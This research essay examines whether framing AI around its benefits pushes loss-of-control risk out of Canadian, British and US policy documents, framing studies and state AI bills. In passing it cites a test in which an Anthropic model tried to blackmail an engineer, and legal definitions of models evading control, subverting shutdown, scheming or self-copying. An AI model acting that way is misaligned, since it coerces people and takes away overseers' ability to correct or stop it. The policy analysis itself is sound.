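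Those figures suggest that the public was much more divided than a reader of the survey questions would expect. If ISED's emphasis on growth had pushed talk of harm out of the answers, mentions of growth and harm would not have been almost level. But the method is crude, since it would count a company's promise of "ethical AI leadership" towards ethical harms and a worker's fear of "automation" towards productivity. Respondents also tend to reuse a question's wording, and ISED had asked repeatedly about investment, industry and ethical standards.

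BetaKit took its four themes from ISED's summary, so it could not find a subject that ISED had left out. Neither BetaKit nor ISED gives a figure for loss of control or catastrophic risk. The answers are public, so a researcher could produce that figure by searching for a broad set of words and reading every result. A search for "control" alone would mostly return answers about Canadian control of data and companies.

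### Fear as an obstacle to adoption

The government launched its strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026. Announcing it, Mark Carney said that AI could shorten waits in emergency rooms and make small businesses more competitive if Canadian values governed it (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) aims to raise the share of businesses that use AI from 12 to 60 per cent by 2034. It puts protection first among its six pillars and gives a reason that any advocate of adoption could accept: "Trust is not a brake on innovation".

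ISED also reported that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity. It cited this figure as evidence of low trust, and called low literacy and low trust "the binding constraints" on wider use of AI. It did not discuss whether the fear might be justified. Later it promised ambitious projects in health and other fields, partly so that Canadians would see AI as a tool and "not an abstraction or threat". The strategy is a clear example of beneficial-use framing because it presents the fear as a problem with the public rather than with the technology.

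The strategy nevertheless includes some measures on advanced AI. ISED promised $50 million to expand the Canadian AI Safety Institute, which will track emerging risks and evaluate models. It also promised to work with frontier AI companies against "cyber and national security threats from advanced AI systems". That commitment may reflect current events more than the consultation, because the AI minister, Evan Solomon, had recently met Anthropic about Mythos, the model unusually good at finding security flaws.

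Misalignment appears only in praise of Canadian research. ISED commended LawZero, a non-profit founded by Yoshua Bengio, for building AI that could oversee other companies' agents and help keep AI "aligned with human interests". It added that such research could become a world-leading solution if "scaled commercially". Officials therefore knew from another source that people were working on the problem, so its absence from the consultation summary cannot explain why the strategy never mentions loss of control.

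The subject may return in a narrower form. In a later consultation, *Enhancing trust in artificial intelligence through increased transparency*, ISED asked which measures would be useful and left open whether it would act. The law firm Miller Thomson describes a federal consultation that covers tracking serious AI incidents and AI agents. Knowing where agents are running would be a first step towards being able to stop them.

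### The Senate committee's deferral

While ISED was drafting the strategy, the Canadian Senate's social affairs committee was conducting its own study. The committee's order of reference, adopted in October 2025, covered the impact of AI in Canada, including "ethics, privacy and safety" and "the risks, benefits and social impact". Between February and May 2026, the committee held six meetings, heard 29 witnesses and received 28 written submissions.

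Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies modern AI, appeared on 26 February. The Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026) records him telling senators that AI might soon help people to make terrible new viruses, and that once machines are more intelligent than people, "We have no idea whether we can stay in control." When Senator Sharon Burey asked him specifically about risks from which humanity could not recover, and what legislators should do, Hinton talked about viruses, the corruption of elections and mass unemployment. He moved to nearer dangers himself, whereas in the US Senate in 2023 a senator had turned a warning about extinction into a question about jobs.

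Senator Katherine Hay then asked what guardrails could deal with the longer-term threat. Hinton replied that nobody knew the solution, that perhaps 1 per cent of AI researchers were working on it, and that governments could try to force more research. In the shorter term, he wanted companies to test chatbots thoroughly before release and publish the results. Senators went on to ask about Canadian data held by American firms and about a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had flagged the killer's ChatGPT account before the attack but alerted nobody.

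In its interim report, the Senate of Canada committee wrote that many experts, "including those who invented critical AI technologies", had told it that AI approaching superintelligence posed an existential threat to humanity. The committee also listed this threat among the worst cases it had heard about, alongside mass job losses and the collapse of trust in information.

None of the seven recommendations mentions loss of control. They cover literacy, adoption, inclusion, jobs, regulation, data and "human-centred" AI. The one on regulation might still help, since the committee asked for testing before deployment, an independent regulator and a law guided by the precautionary principle. As Canadian governments interpret that principle, a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone decisions when the possible harm is serious or irreversible. Loss of control fits this principle well,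 but a minister could carry out the whole recommendation with rules that cover only chatbots and hiring tools.

Instead, the committee listed emergency planning for superintelligence among its priorities for later phases of the study, which postponed a decision on the proposal without dropping it. Hinton or anyone else can hold the committee to this written commitment, but no minister has to respond to it. The order of reference requires a final report by 31 December 2026. The committee also hoped to hear more about positive uses of AI in the later phases, because its first hearings had focused more on risks. It welcomed the government's strategy as broadly in line with its own findings and did not remark that the threat was missing from it.

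The wording of the order probably helped the warning survive, but the committee's way of weighing evidence probably helped more. Senators chose to hear 29 people, including Hinton and Bengio, and recorded in endnotes who had said what. A Nobel laureate's warning counts for a great deal in that setting, whereas in the survey it would have been one of 64,600 answers. A ministry looking for common themes will tend to miss rare concerns, and a committee will tend to overweight famous people's concerns. Both can happen without anyone promoting AI's benefits.

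### The Lords' judgement

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*. The committee had asked for evidence on the opportunities and risks of the next three years, heard 41 witnesses and read more than 900 pages of written evidence. It mainly complained that the British government had become too focused on a narrow view of AI safety. It wanted ministers to give more weight to opportunities, and warned that the country would otherwise fall behind and depend on foreign technology firms.

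This reverses the usual displacement claim, since the peers thought talk of danger was crowding out talk of benefits. They warned that fear of extinction could distract from immediate harms, and said it should not draw the government away from AI's opportunities either. They also worried that large companies might shape safety rules to suit themselves, and asked for safeguards against regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the firms it oversees.

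The committee also assessed severe risks, separating existential risk (a threat to humanity as a whole) from catastrophes that might kill thousands of people in Britain and cost tens of billions of pounds. It judged it almost certain that existential risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten. It thought a catastrophe unlikely within three years but would not rule one out, because more capable models were coming and anyone could download some of them.

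Because there were no early-warning indicators yet, the peers asked the government's AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of how a catastrophe could happen and what signs would precede it. They also wanted mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and powers to suspend a model's release or withdraw it from the market. Of the official documents from Canada, Australia and Britain discussed so far, the Lords report calls most explicitly for more attention to benefits, and it also proposes some of the firmest duties on developers of dangerous models.

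Critics could say that the committee's three-year horizon was too short for a danger that depends on future models, or that even a low probability of extinction justifies more than monitoring. Anyone can check the forecast when it ends in early 2027. The committee's choice of horizon and its enthusiasm for the technology may have influenced its answer, but readers can see both. Canadians who mentioned loss of control in ISED's survey, if there were any, have no such judgement to contest. They would have to search the published answers to find out whether anyone else had raised it, and even then they would not know whether an official had considered the subject or a language model had classified it under "trust".

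## Whether framing changes what legislators attend to

Reports and transcripts can show where a risk dropped out of a process, but they rarely show whether framing was the cause. Senators who repeated industry's promises about curing cancer may have believed them before any witness spoke. To test whether framing affects what legislators attend to, researchers need a long record that shows whose statements changed first, or an experiment that controls what each legislator receives. Daniel Schiff, the political scientist who coded the federal AI documents, has used both methods.

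### Three years of tweets

For the 2024 study of AI frames, Schiff gathered about 1.1 million tweets that members of Congress sent between 2017 and 2019. Only 1,477 were about AI, and roughly half the members who used Twitter never mentioned AI. Schiff compared these with 4.9 million tweets from the public tagged #AI and 5,773 articles in *The New York Times*.

Keyword lists determined whether a message was classified as using an innovation, ethics or competition frame, or some combination. The innovation frame is closest to beneficial-use framing, since its keywords include "boost", "opportunity" and "invest", but it is more about economic growth than about uses in hospitals or schools.

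Attention to AI was rising in these years, and two rising trends look related even when neither affects the other. In most of the models, Schiff therefore used changes from one week to the next instead of totals, and accounted for the way an unusual week tends to affect the following ones. This tested whether Congress tweeted more about AI than expected in the weeks when the public did. The results below are for a rise of one standard deviation in the public's tweets, roughly the difference between an ordinary week and a fairly busy one.

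| Frame | Congress's average tweets per week | Extra tweets in a busier week | Increase | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All AI tweets | 6.66 | 1.49 | 22.4% | 0.003 |
| Innovation | 2.28 | 0.46 | 20.2% | 0.015 |
| Ethics | 1.98 | 0.26 | 13.1% | 0.149 |
| Competition | 0.81 | 0.03 | 3.7% | 0.733 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a relationship at least this strong if none existed. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The results for all tweets and for innovation meet that threshold, but the other two do not. The reverse relationship was weak, as a similar rise in Congress's tweets was associated with only 2.4 per cent more tweets from the public. However, Congress posted only 1,477 tweets compared with the public's 4.9 million, so a large effect would be unlikely.

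Schiff also ran a second kind of model, in which each group's tweets or articles from previous weeks help predict what the others do next. The public's earlier tweets accounted for 9 to 10 per cent of the variation in Congress's tweets, and the newspaper's articles for 4 to 5 per cent. But when Schiff reran the first kind of model with the public's tweets from one, two or three weeks earlier, the relationship weakened and was no longer significant, so most of it arose within a single week. An event that set everybody tweeting at once, such as a scandal or a product launch, would produce the same pattern, and Schiff warns that the models leave such events out.

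The "public" in this study consisted of people who used the hashtag #AI, who are probably younger, better educated and more often male than other Americans. About 19 per cent of their tweets used the innovation frame and 5 per cent the ethics frame.

### A significant result beside a non-significant one

Schiff's estimates are too imprecise to support the paper's conclusion that the public influenced Congress only when it discussed AI's economic side. The p-value implies a plausible range of about −0.1 to 0.6 extra tweets a week for the effect of the public's ethics tweets. That range includes both zero and 0.46, the estimate for innovation, so talk of ethics may have had no effect or as much effect as talk of innovation.

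To show that two effects differ, a researcher has to test the difference between them:

z = (b₁ − b₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

Here b₁ and b₂ are the two estimates, and SE₁ and SE₂ are their standard errors, which measure how uncertain each estimate is. The published p-values imply standard errors of about 0.19 for innovation and 0.18 for ethics. If the estimates are independent, z is 0.20 divided by 0.26, or about 0.8. A gap normally counts as significant only if z is about 2 or more. Chance alone would produce a gap this large more than 40 per cent of the time.

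One of Schiff's additional checks supports the claim better. Among the 42 members who tweeted about AI at least ten times, the estimate for innovation was much larger than the one for ethics, and the same calculation gives a z of almost 2. But the size of the effect is hard to believe, because Schiff puts it at about six extra innovation tweets a week from these 42 people, when the whole of Congress averaged 2.28.

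The weekly models also provide little evidence about the largest change in the data. At the start of 2017, almost none of Congress's AI tweets used the ethics frame. By the end of 2019 about half did, more than used the innovation frame. Hashtag users probably did not cause this change, since the public's share rose only from 5 or 6 per cent to 8. But the models remove long trends, so they could not have detected such an effect if there had been one.

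The tweets suggest that the frames coexist rather than displace one another. A tweet could have several labels, so a rise in one frame's share did not require a fall in another's, and Schiff's supplementary models show that tweets about innovation also became more frequent over the three years. Members mostly used one frame at a time, so there is little sign that they used one to advance another, though a tweet leaves little room to argue that safety will help adoption.

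### What counted as ethics

Schiff's ethics list includes "human control" and "misuse", but also privacy, bias, unemployment, the environment and democracy. A senator who feared that nobody could stop an AI system and one who wanted limits on facial recognition would both have added one to the same total. So would a member who promised that self-driving cars would make roads safer, because the list covers every word that begins with "safe". A warning that terrorists might use AI to design a weapon would probably have counted as competition, because "weapon" is on the competition list. None of the lists includes "extinction", "superintelligence" or "shutdown".

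The keyword lists do capture what Schiff meant by ethics. When Schiff read 1,000 of Congress's messages, 98 per cent of those the keywords had marked as ethics belonged there, and the keywords had found 87 per cent of all the ethics messages. But the growth of the ethics frame from nothing to half of all AI tweets does not show that loss of control gained any attention. An earlier analysis for the US Department of Homeland Security, which Schiff mentions, gave "Threat to Humanity" its own frame. One person could read all 1,477 tweets in a few days and count how many belong in that frame.

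### Emails to 7,300 offices

Schiff and Schiff (2023), in *Narratives and expert information in agenda-setting*, avoided the problem of hidden causes by choosing at random what each legislator received. Late in 2021, Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff worked with an AI think tank to email about 7,300 US state legislative offices, practically all of them. The emails came in six versions. Each invited the legislator to a webinar on AI, and each used one of three approaches:

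- a narrative, such as the story of Robert Williams, whom police wrongly arrested because of facial recognition
- expert information, with a fact sheet
- basic background on the think tank, which served as the control

Each version also used either an economic frame, which stressed technological competition, or an ethical frame. The researchers recorded whether anyone in the office clicked a link, registered for the webinar or attended it.

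Narratives worked about as well as expert information, raising engagement by 34 per cent over the control, compared with 28 per cent for expert information. The frame made no detectable difference. Schiff and Schiff report that legislators of both parties were just as engaged by social impacts as by economic competition, which surprised them because so much AI policy treats AI as a tool of innovation. Offices in well-staffed legislatures engaged more, as did those in states that had not yet passed any law on AI.

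This is the best evidence so far that legislators don't ignore a message just because it is about harm. It is also evidence against one interpretation of the tweets, that politicians only listen to good news about the economy.

A study that finds no difference between frames may still have missed a modest one. Suppose that half the offices received each frame and that 5 per cent of offices clicked on the email. The margin of error on the difference would be about one percentage point, or a fifth of the click rate. An ethically framed email could therefore draw 10 per cent fewer clicks without the researchers noticing, though they could have detected a large gap.

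The experiment did not include the competition that theories of limited attention describe. Each office received one message about AI, and staff could click on it in seconds without giving anything up. The researchers also did not compare a hospital's case for AI with a warning about loss of control. Their economic frame was about rivalry between countries, and their ethical story had a named victim and a police force to blame. In 2021 nobody could have told a comparable true story about an AI system that escaped its developers. The success of narratives suggests that warnings about loss of control may have gained more from recent incidents, such as OpenAI's breach of the Australian health portal, than from better statistics.

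### How seldom lobbyists change a frame

Political scientists studied lobbyists' frames long before they studied AI, mostly by interviewing the lobbyists. Baumgartner and Mahoney (2007), in *The Two Faces of Framing*, distinguish the frame that one lobbyist uses from the way a whole policy community comes to see an issue. Mahoney interviewed 82 lobbyists in Brussels, and 28 said they changed their arguments to suit the audience. A trade association opposing chemicals rules told Green members of the European Parliament that regulators should test dangerous substances before salt, and told the Left about two million jobs. The other 54 used the same arguments with everyone, some because they had only one institution to persuade and some because they worried about looking dishonest.

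Changing the collective frame is harder. Berry, Baumgartner and colleagues (2007) interviewed more than 300 advocates who worked on 98 randomly chosen issues in Washington, research that also led to *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009). Baumgartner and Mahoney report that the team found most issues kept the same definition most of the time. Advocates watch each other and answer each other's arguments, and the professionals in a field already know its main considerations, so a clever new description seldom surprises them. Baumgartner and Mahoney add that researchers had hardly any systematic evidence on how often reframing attempts succeed.

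If that is true of AI, a trade association could not easily make legislators forget a danger they already took seriously. But the group that wants a shutdown duty would also struggle once officials saw AI as a technology to adopt. Lobbyists were already working on the 98 issues, and an established community of experts kept the definitions of those issues stable. AI had no such community in Congress in 2017, which may be why the ethics frame spread so quickly.

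The dominant framing of an issue sometimes changes, and policy can change with it. Baumgartner, De Boef and Boydstun read about 4,000 newspaper articles on the American death penalty from 1960 to 2005. Coverage focused on morality and the constitution until the conviction of innocent people became the dominant frame. They linked the mix of frames to the number of death sentences each year, after accounting for crime rates and public opinion. DNA tests showing that some prisoners were innocent contributed to the change in framing. For AI, too, a new frame and the evidence behind it may arrive together, which would make it hard to attribute any effect to the framing alone.

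Junk and Rasmussen's *Framing by the Flock*, which they summarise in *Framing and lobbying success* (2018), examines lobbying in the news on 50 policy issues in five European countries. They found that an advocate's own choice of frame did not affect lobbying success, but a frame shared by the advocate's whole camp did, especially when the camp spoke with "one voice".

Hospitals, farmers and software firms can all say that slow adoption of AI wastes money and loses lives. People who worry about AI disagree over whether the danger is biased hiring, biological weapons or systems that nobody can stop, and some of them think the other concerns are a distraction. Junk and Rasmussen found that camps tend to do better when they unite around a frame, which suggests that the camp promoting adoption should do better, though nobody has measured how united either camp is. Camps may also find it easier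 to agree when they have a strong case, so unity could partly reflect likely success rather than cause it.

Influence also runs from officials to lobbyists. For *Framing in context*, Klüver, Mahoney and Opper (2015) compiled the frames of more than 3,000 interest groups in 44 European debates. They expected groups to fit their arguments to the European Commission department drafting the proposal. Like several other studies at the time, theirs found that frames vary strongly with the case. If a submission on AI praises growth because the industry ministry is reading it, a researcher who later finds growth in the ministry's strategy could easily mistake the ministry's influence on the group for the group's influence on the ministry. Researchers could make the same mistake with the comments on the US AI Action Plan.

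### Frames in state bills

State legislatures offer some evidence on whether a frame can change the text of an AI law. For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) surveyed state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced four AI measures that became law in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

The survey went to the offices that had received the earlier emails, and 129 of them replied, about 2 per cent. Legislators chose between a statement that AI's benefits are tremendous and its risks manageable, and one that its social and ethical risks are a major concern. Seventy-three per cent chose the second, including 76 per cent of Democrats and 70 per cent of Republicans. So most of these legislators had not adopted the benefit frame, despite its prominence in federal policy. Respondents were probably more interested in AI than their colleagues,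 and 65 per cent were Republicans, compared with 54 per cent of all state legislators.

The parties agreed about risk in general but divided over particular risks and remedies. Two-thirds of the Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38 per cent of the Republicans. In Illinois, both parties supported a 2019 law requiring employers to tell applicants when AI would analyse their video interviews, but two years later some Republicans voted against an amendment requiring certain employers to report applicants' race. Colorado's 2021 law against discrimination in insurance algorithms passed on a party-line vote.

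Idaho's 2019 law comes closest to displacement. It dealt with software that assesses defendants to help decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the software could reproduce racial bias, and the bill required proof that it did not. Mark Manweiler, who represented the state's criminal defence lawyers, called bias in algorithms "a theoretical potential problem" and opposed the bill because he said it would block a reform that could replace an unfair system of cash bail. His argument appealed to AI's benefits, though the lawyers he represented did not sell the software. Another opponent denied that the software was racially biased, and others doubted that anybody could prove a system free of bias.

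The sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then stressed transparency, arguing that people should at least be able to see inside the "black box". After opponents had praised what AI could do, legislators removed the requirement to prove the software unbiased but kept the provisions against secrecy, and the bill passed unanimously. The hearing record can't show how much the benefit argument contributed, because doubts about feasibility might have been enough to remove the requirement. Opponents of rules on loss of control also call that danger theoretical, and they would find it easier to persuade legislators, since racial bias in courts is much better documented than loss of control.

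The bill's most active supporter outside the legislature was the American Bail Coalition, a trade group of bail insurers, which stood to lose business if judges released more defendants on an algorithm's advice. The coalition's director helped draft the bill and later amend it. An industry can therefore lobby for AI regulation when the technology threatens its business. Jacobson and colleagues studied only measures that passed, so their cases would not include a frame that kept a bill from being written.

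### Since 2022

None of these three studies covers the period since ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy*, an interview with two researchers, describes newer work. Parinandi and colleagues found that partisan alignment and the capacity of state legislatures affect where AI laws protect consumers and where they promote economic development. Ha studied themes in national debate, including innovation and security. *Who sets the AI Agenda?*, a paper for an April 2026 conference, applies topic modelling, a way of finding groups of words that occur together, to presidential speeches and congressional records. Chueri and Törnberg's study of parliaments runs to April 2026. This newer work helps map what politicians discuss, but researchers would need to add a test of influence to show that one frame changed the attention another received.

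The older findings may no longer hold. In 2021 legislators in both parties responded similarly to the emails, and few AI companies had organised lobbying in the states. By March 2026, according to Axios' *The exclusive Democratic group chat shaping AI policy* (2026), Democratic state lawmakers were sharing bill language and notes on industry pressure in a private chat called "Frontier AI Legislators", while political funds that want lighter regulation spent record sums against candidates who back tougher rules. Legislators who received an email about AI's dangers now would already have heard their party's position.

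### The missing comparison

Schiff used time-series models to test whether one group's use of a frame predicted another group's use of the same frame, but did not test whether Congress talked less about ethics after the public talked more about innovation, as displacement would predict. The weekly counts needed for that test already exist for 2017 to 2019. A useful version would cover the years since 2022 and count mentions of loss of control and misuse separately from mentions of ethics.

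An experiment could test displacement more directly. Researchers might send some offices an email about AI's value to hospitals, send others an unrelated message, and a week later invite all of them to a briefing on AI systems that people cannot shut down. If offices sent the hospital email accepted at a lower rate, the email would have displaced some attention to the risk. A higher rate would suggest that hearing about AI's benefits makes offices more willing to hear about its dangers. Researchers could also measure support for legislation, as Zelizer (2018) did in *How Responsive Are Legislators to Policy Information?*, which randomly assigned state legislators to receive policy research on pending proposals.

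Neither design would test the decisions that probably matter most, such as which questions a ministry asks or which witnesses a chair calls. Too few people make those decisions for an experiment, and they would not let a researcher randomize their choices. The best evidence on these decisions will still come from close comparisons, such as between the questions the House subcommittee asked about electricity in 2025 and those it asked about destruction in 2026 under the same chair.

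## Which risks appear in bills and laws

In March 2026 the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* made 27 recommendations for what Congress should put into a national AI law. They fall under seven headings: protecting children, strengthening communities, supporting creators, preventing censorship, enabling innovation, training workers, and replacing burdensome state AI laws with a national standard.

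Most of the risks officials named harm people a member of Congress could meet. The recommendations cover the sexual exploitation of minors, self-harm, deepfakes, scams against older people, rising household electricity bills, copied voices and faces, and government pressure on AI companies to censor speech. They never use the terms "misuse" or "loss of control", though scams and deepfakes are misuse in the ordinary sense.

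The recommendations mention frontier models once, between items on scams and grants for small businesses. Under that recommendation, national security agencies should be able to understand what these models can do and "any associated national security considerations", and should consult developers when planning for "potential concerns". Eight months earlier, the AI Action Plan had explicitly named cyberattacks and biological weapons.

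The officials' instructions partly explain this. *A new framework to create alignment on national AI legislation*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, traces the document to a December 2025 executive order that asked two presidential advisers for recommendations on a uniform federal framework. The recommendations were therefore mainly about who should make the rules. David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, summed up the priorities as "5 Cs", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness.

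The benefit frame is strongest in the recommendations on institutions. The White House wanted to speed up the use of AI "across sectors", asked Congress not to create any new federal rulemaking body for AI, and preferred existing regulators and industry-led standards. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and children, but would lose the power to regulate AI development or to penalise developers when someone else breaks the law with their models. Because a company can lose control of a model during development, the proposal would stop states from regulating that risk without giving any federal body the power to issue binding rules on it.

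The framework is not binding, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Congress also had other proposals before it, including Senator Marsha Blackburn's TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. In June, the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group, backed a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, but House Democrats immediately signalled opposition, according to Legis1 (2026).

### The bills of 2023 and 2024

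Harm was a common subject in earlier federal bills. *Governance at a Crossroads* (Carvão, Ancheva and colleagues, 2025) covers 150 AI bills from the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025). The researchers used software to match each bill's most distinctive words to ten subjects, then checked the labels with GPT-4o. The main subject was responsible and ethical AI in 71 bills, national security in 24, antitrust in five and copyright in four. The rest were spread over safety and several other subjects. Industrial policy became prominent only when the researchers also counted each bill's secondary subjects.

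Benefit framing did not keep concern about harm out of the bills that members wrote. The labels are less informative about the most severe risks, because "safety" could cover both a faulty medical device and an AI system that nobody can stop.

None of the 150 bills became law, and only 11.3 per cent got out of committee. The previous Congress had enacted six of 75. One policy adviser told the researchers that "almost no bill passes Congress the first time it's introduced" and that an idea usually needs two to five years. A congressional staffer said supporters of regulation had not yet made an effective case for it. Inexperience with a new subject could account for much of the failure, and it affected bills on ethics as much as bills on safety.

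The AI provisions that Congress did pass were in the annual defence bill. They included measures to identify high-risk models and create an AI Security Center. Congress can therefore legislate on severe risks when they fall under the defence committees, whose main bill passes nearly every year.

### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. It aimed to prevent "critical harms", including cyberattacks and the creation of weapons of mass destruction (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The bill covered models whose training cost more than $100 million and used more than 10^26 computing operations.

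The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis of the bill that followed SB 1047, describes the heavy duties that SB 1047 would have placed on developers. Before training a model, a developer would have needed the ability to shut down the whole system, which is close to the duty that the small research group wants. Developers could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk, and they would have had to hire outside auditors and answer to a new state Board of Frontier Models. If a model caused harm, its developer could have faced a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence.

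Brice (2024), in *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*, reported that technology companies called the bill an innovation killer and lobbied intensely against it. Wiener responded in an interview with the public broadcaster KQED that the risks were "not science fiction at all." He said people were already trying to shut down electric grids and build chemical weapons, and that large models could make this easier.

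Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk setting or made critical decisions, which is the argument for regulating uses of AI. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems were developing. His argument about AI's benefits takes up one clause, which warns about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good".

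Newsom also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. Because he gave reasons for rejecting the bill, the veto does not count as displacement. Those reasons may not have been the decisive ones, but they can be tested against another bill on the same subject, which he signed a year later.

### What SB 53 kept

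SB 53 defines "catastrophic risk" as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must be doing at least one of the following:

- giving "expert-level assistance" with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"
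- "Evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

California's SB 53 covers both the benefits of AI and severe risks such as loss of control. The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), opens with the state's leadership in AI and the promise of advances in medicine, wildfire forecasting and climate science. A few paragraphs later, it lists hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as possible catastrophes. The act also plans a public computing cluster for researchers.

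The companies' duties are much lighter than in SB 1047. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report on each new model. Even before a model has any customers, they must send the state summaries of the risks from using it internally, including the risk that it evades oversight. But there is no shutdown duty, state board, or ban on releasing a dangerous model.

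Legislators had also weakened the bill to meet opponents' concerns. They removed independent audits and whistleblower protection for contractors, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million. They also narrowed the list of incidents that companies must report. A company must report "Loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury". If an agent copied itself to rented servers and hurt nobody, the company would probably have to report it only if the model had deceived its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Companies might not have had to report the breach of the Australian health portal, in which nobody was physically hurt.

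### Who argued over SB 53

More than 50 organisations with very different concerns registered support for SB 53, including groups concerned with human extinction, a state federation of labour unions, Mothers Against Media Addiction, privacy campaigners and the University of California. Anthropic also supported the bill, writing that its requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier companies already followed. It praised disclosure over the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the year before. Wiener said that SB 53 would show that "safety does not stifle success".

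Nine business groups opposed the bill or asked for changes. Three of them, the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and CCIA, wrote a joint letter that mentions AI's "immense promise" once, near the end. Most of the letter concerns fines for paperwork errors, trade secrets, reporting deadlines and whistleblower law. In California, CCIA signed a letter arguing that the bill "should focus on model risk, not developer size", since a small company could build a dangerous model that the bill would not cover. A year later, it advised British regulators to concentrate on particular uses of AI instead.

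Newsom's first objection to SB 1047 was also that it overlooked small models. Experts he appointed after the veto warned against thresholds based on the size of the developer, but on 29 September 2025 he signed SB 53, whose main duties depend on revenue as well as computing power. The act partly addresses the objection by requiring the state's technology department to review the definitions every year. Still, the worry about small models can hardly have decided the veto, because SB 53 is open to the same objection. The obvious difference between the two bills is how much they cost developers.

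The evidence had also changed. The experts' report gave the governor a basis for rules on transparency and incident reporting, and the committee's analysis cited newer tests, including one in which an Anthropic model tried to blackmail an engineer. The committee conceded that specialists disagreed about the risk and that the body of evidence was small but growing.

### New York and Illinois

New York legislators passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The California committee found that the act defined the risks much as SB 53 did.

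Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December after making the legislature agree to amend it. She justified the amendments in a memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by saying that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". But City & State New York (2025) reported that she had proposed a complete rewrite at the request of "wealthy and powerful AI developers". According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), she threatened to replace the text with California's law or veto the bill, until the sponsor, Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that kept several of his provisions.

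In a post on X quoted by City & State New York, Hochul wrote that she cared about protecting people from AI's harms and that the federal government did not. She signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, a week after the White House asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development. According to a law firm's alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), the act takes effect in January 2027, shares some key definitions with SB 53, and gives a new office in the state's financial regulator the power to write rules. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* notes that most state AI laws and proposals deal with bias, discrimination or consumer matters instead.

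Illinois adopted one of the duties that California had dropped, annual independent audits of large frontier developers. Its SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires the audits from 2028 and is the first state law to do so, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The California amendments therefore did not settle how much a state could require of developers.

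### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill

On the day Newsom signed SB 53, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a stricter bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). It would create a testing programme in the Energy Department, and nobody could release a model trained with more than 10^26 operations without taking part. Companies would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day.

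The bill's definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" has seven parts. One covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", and another covers one that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators", which is a definition of misalignment. A third covers any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", so an ordinary software fault could count. The bill separately lists "scheming behavior", weaponisation by hostile states or terrorists, threats to critical infrastructure, and the erosion of civil liberties and healthy labour markets. Officials would also have to draw up options for preventing or managing superintelligence, possibly including nationalisation.

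The sponsors justified the programme as a source of "data-driven options", which answers the complaint that there is too little evidence to regulate. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reported critically that models would need government testing "and approval" before release, but the bill does not require a model to pass. A company could comply by taking part and then release a model that had done badly, unless Congress later adopted stricter rules.

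The Senate referred the bill to its Commerce Committee, which had received more AI bills than any other Senate committee in the previous Congress. LegisLetter's *S. 2938* listed no further action as of June 2026.

### Why some risks get through

| Measure | Loss of control in the text | Strongest demand on developers | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Duty to be able to shut a model down | No release of models that pose an unreasonable risk | Vetoed, September 2024 |
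| SB 53 | Evading the control of developer or user | Publish and follow a safety framework | Signed, September 2025 |
| RAISE Act, final version | Some key definitions shared with SB 53 | Similar to SB 53, with state rulemaking | In effect from January 2027 |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Seven-part definition | Federal testing before release | No action by June 2026 |
| White House framework | None | None specific to frontier models | Recommendations only |

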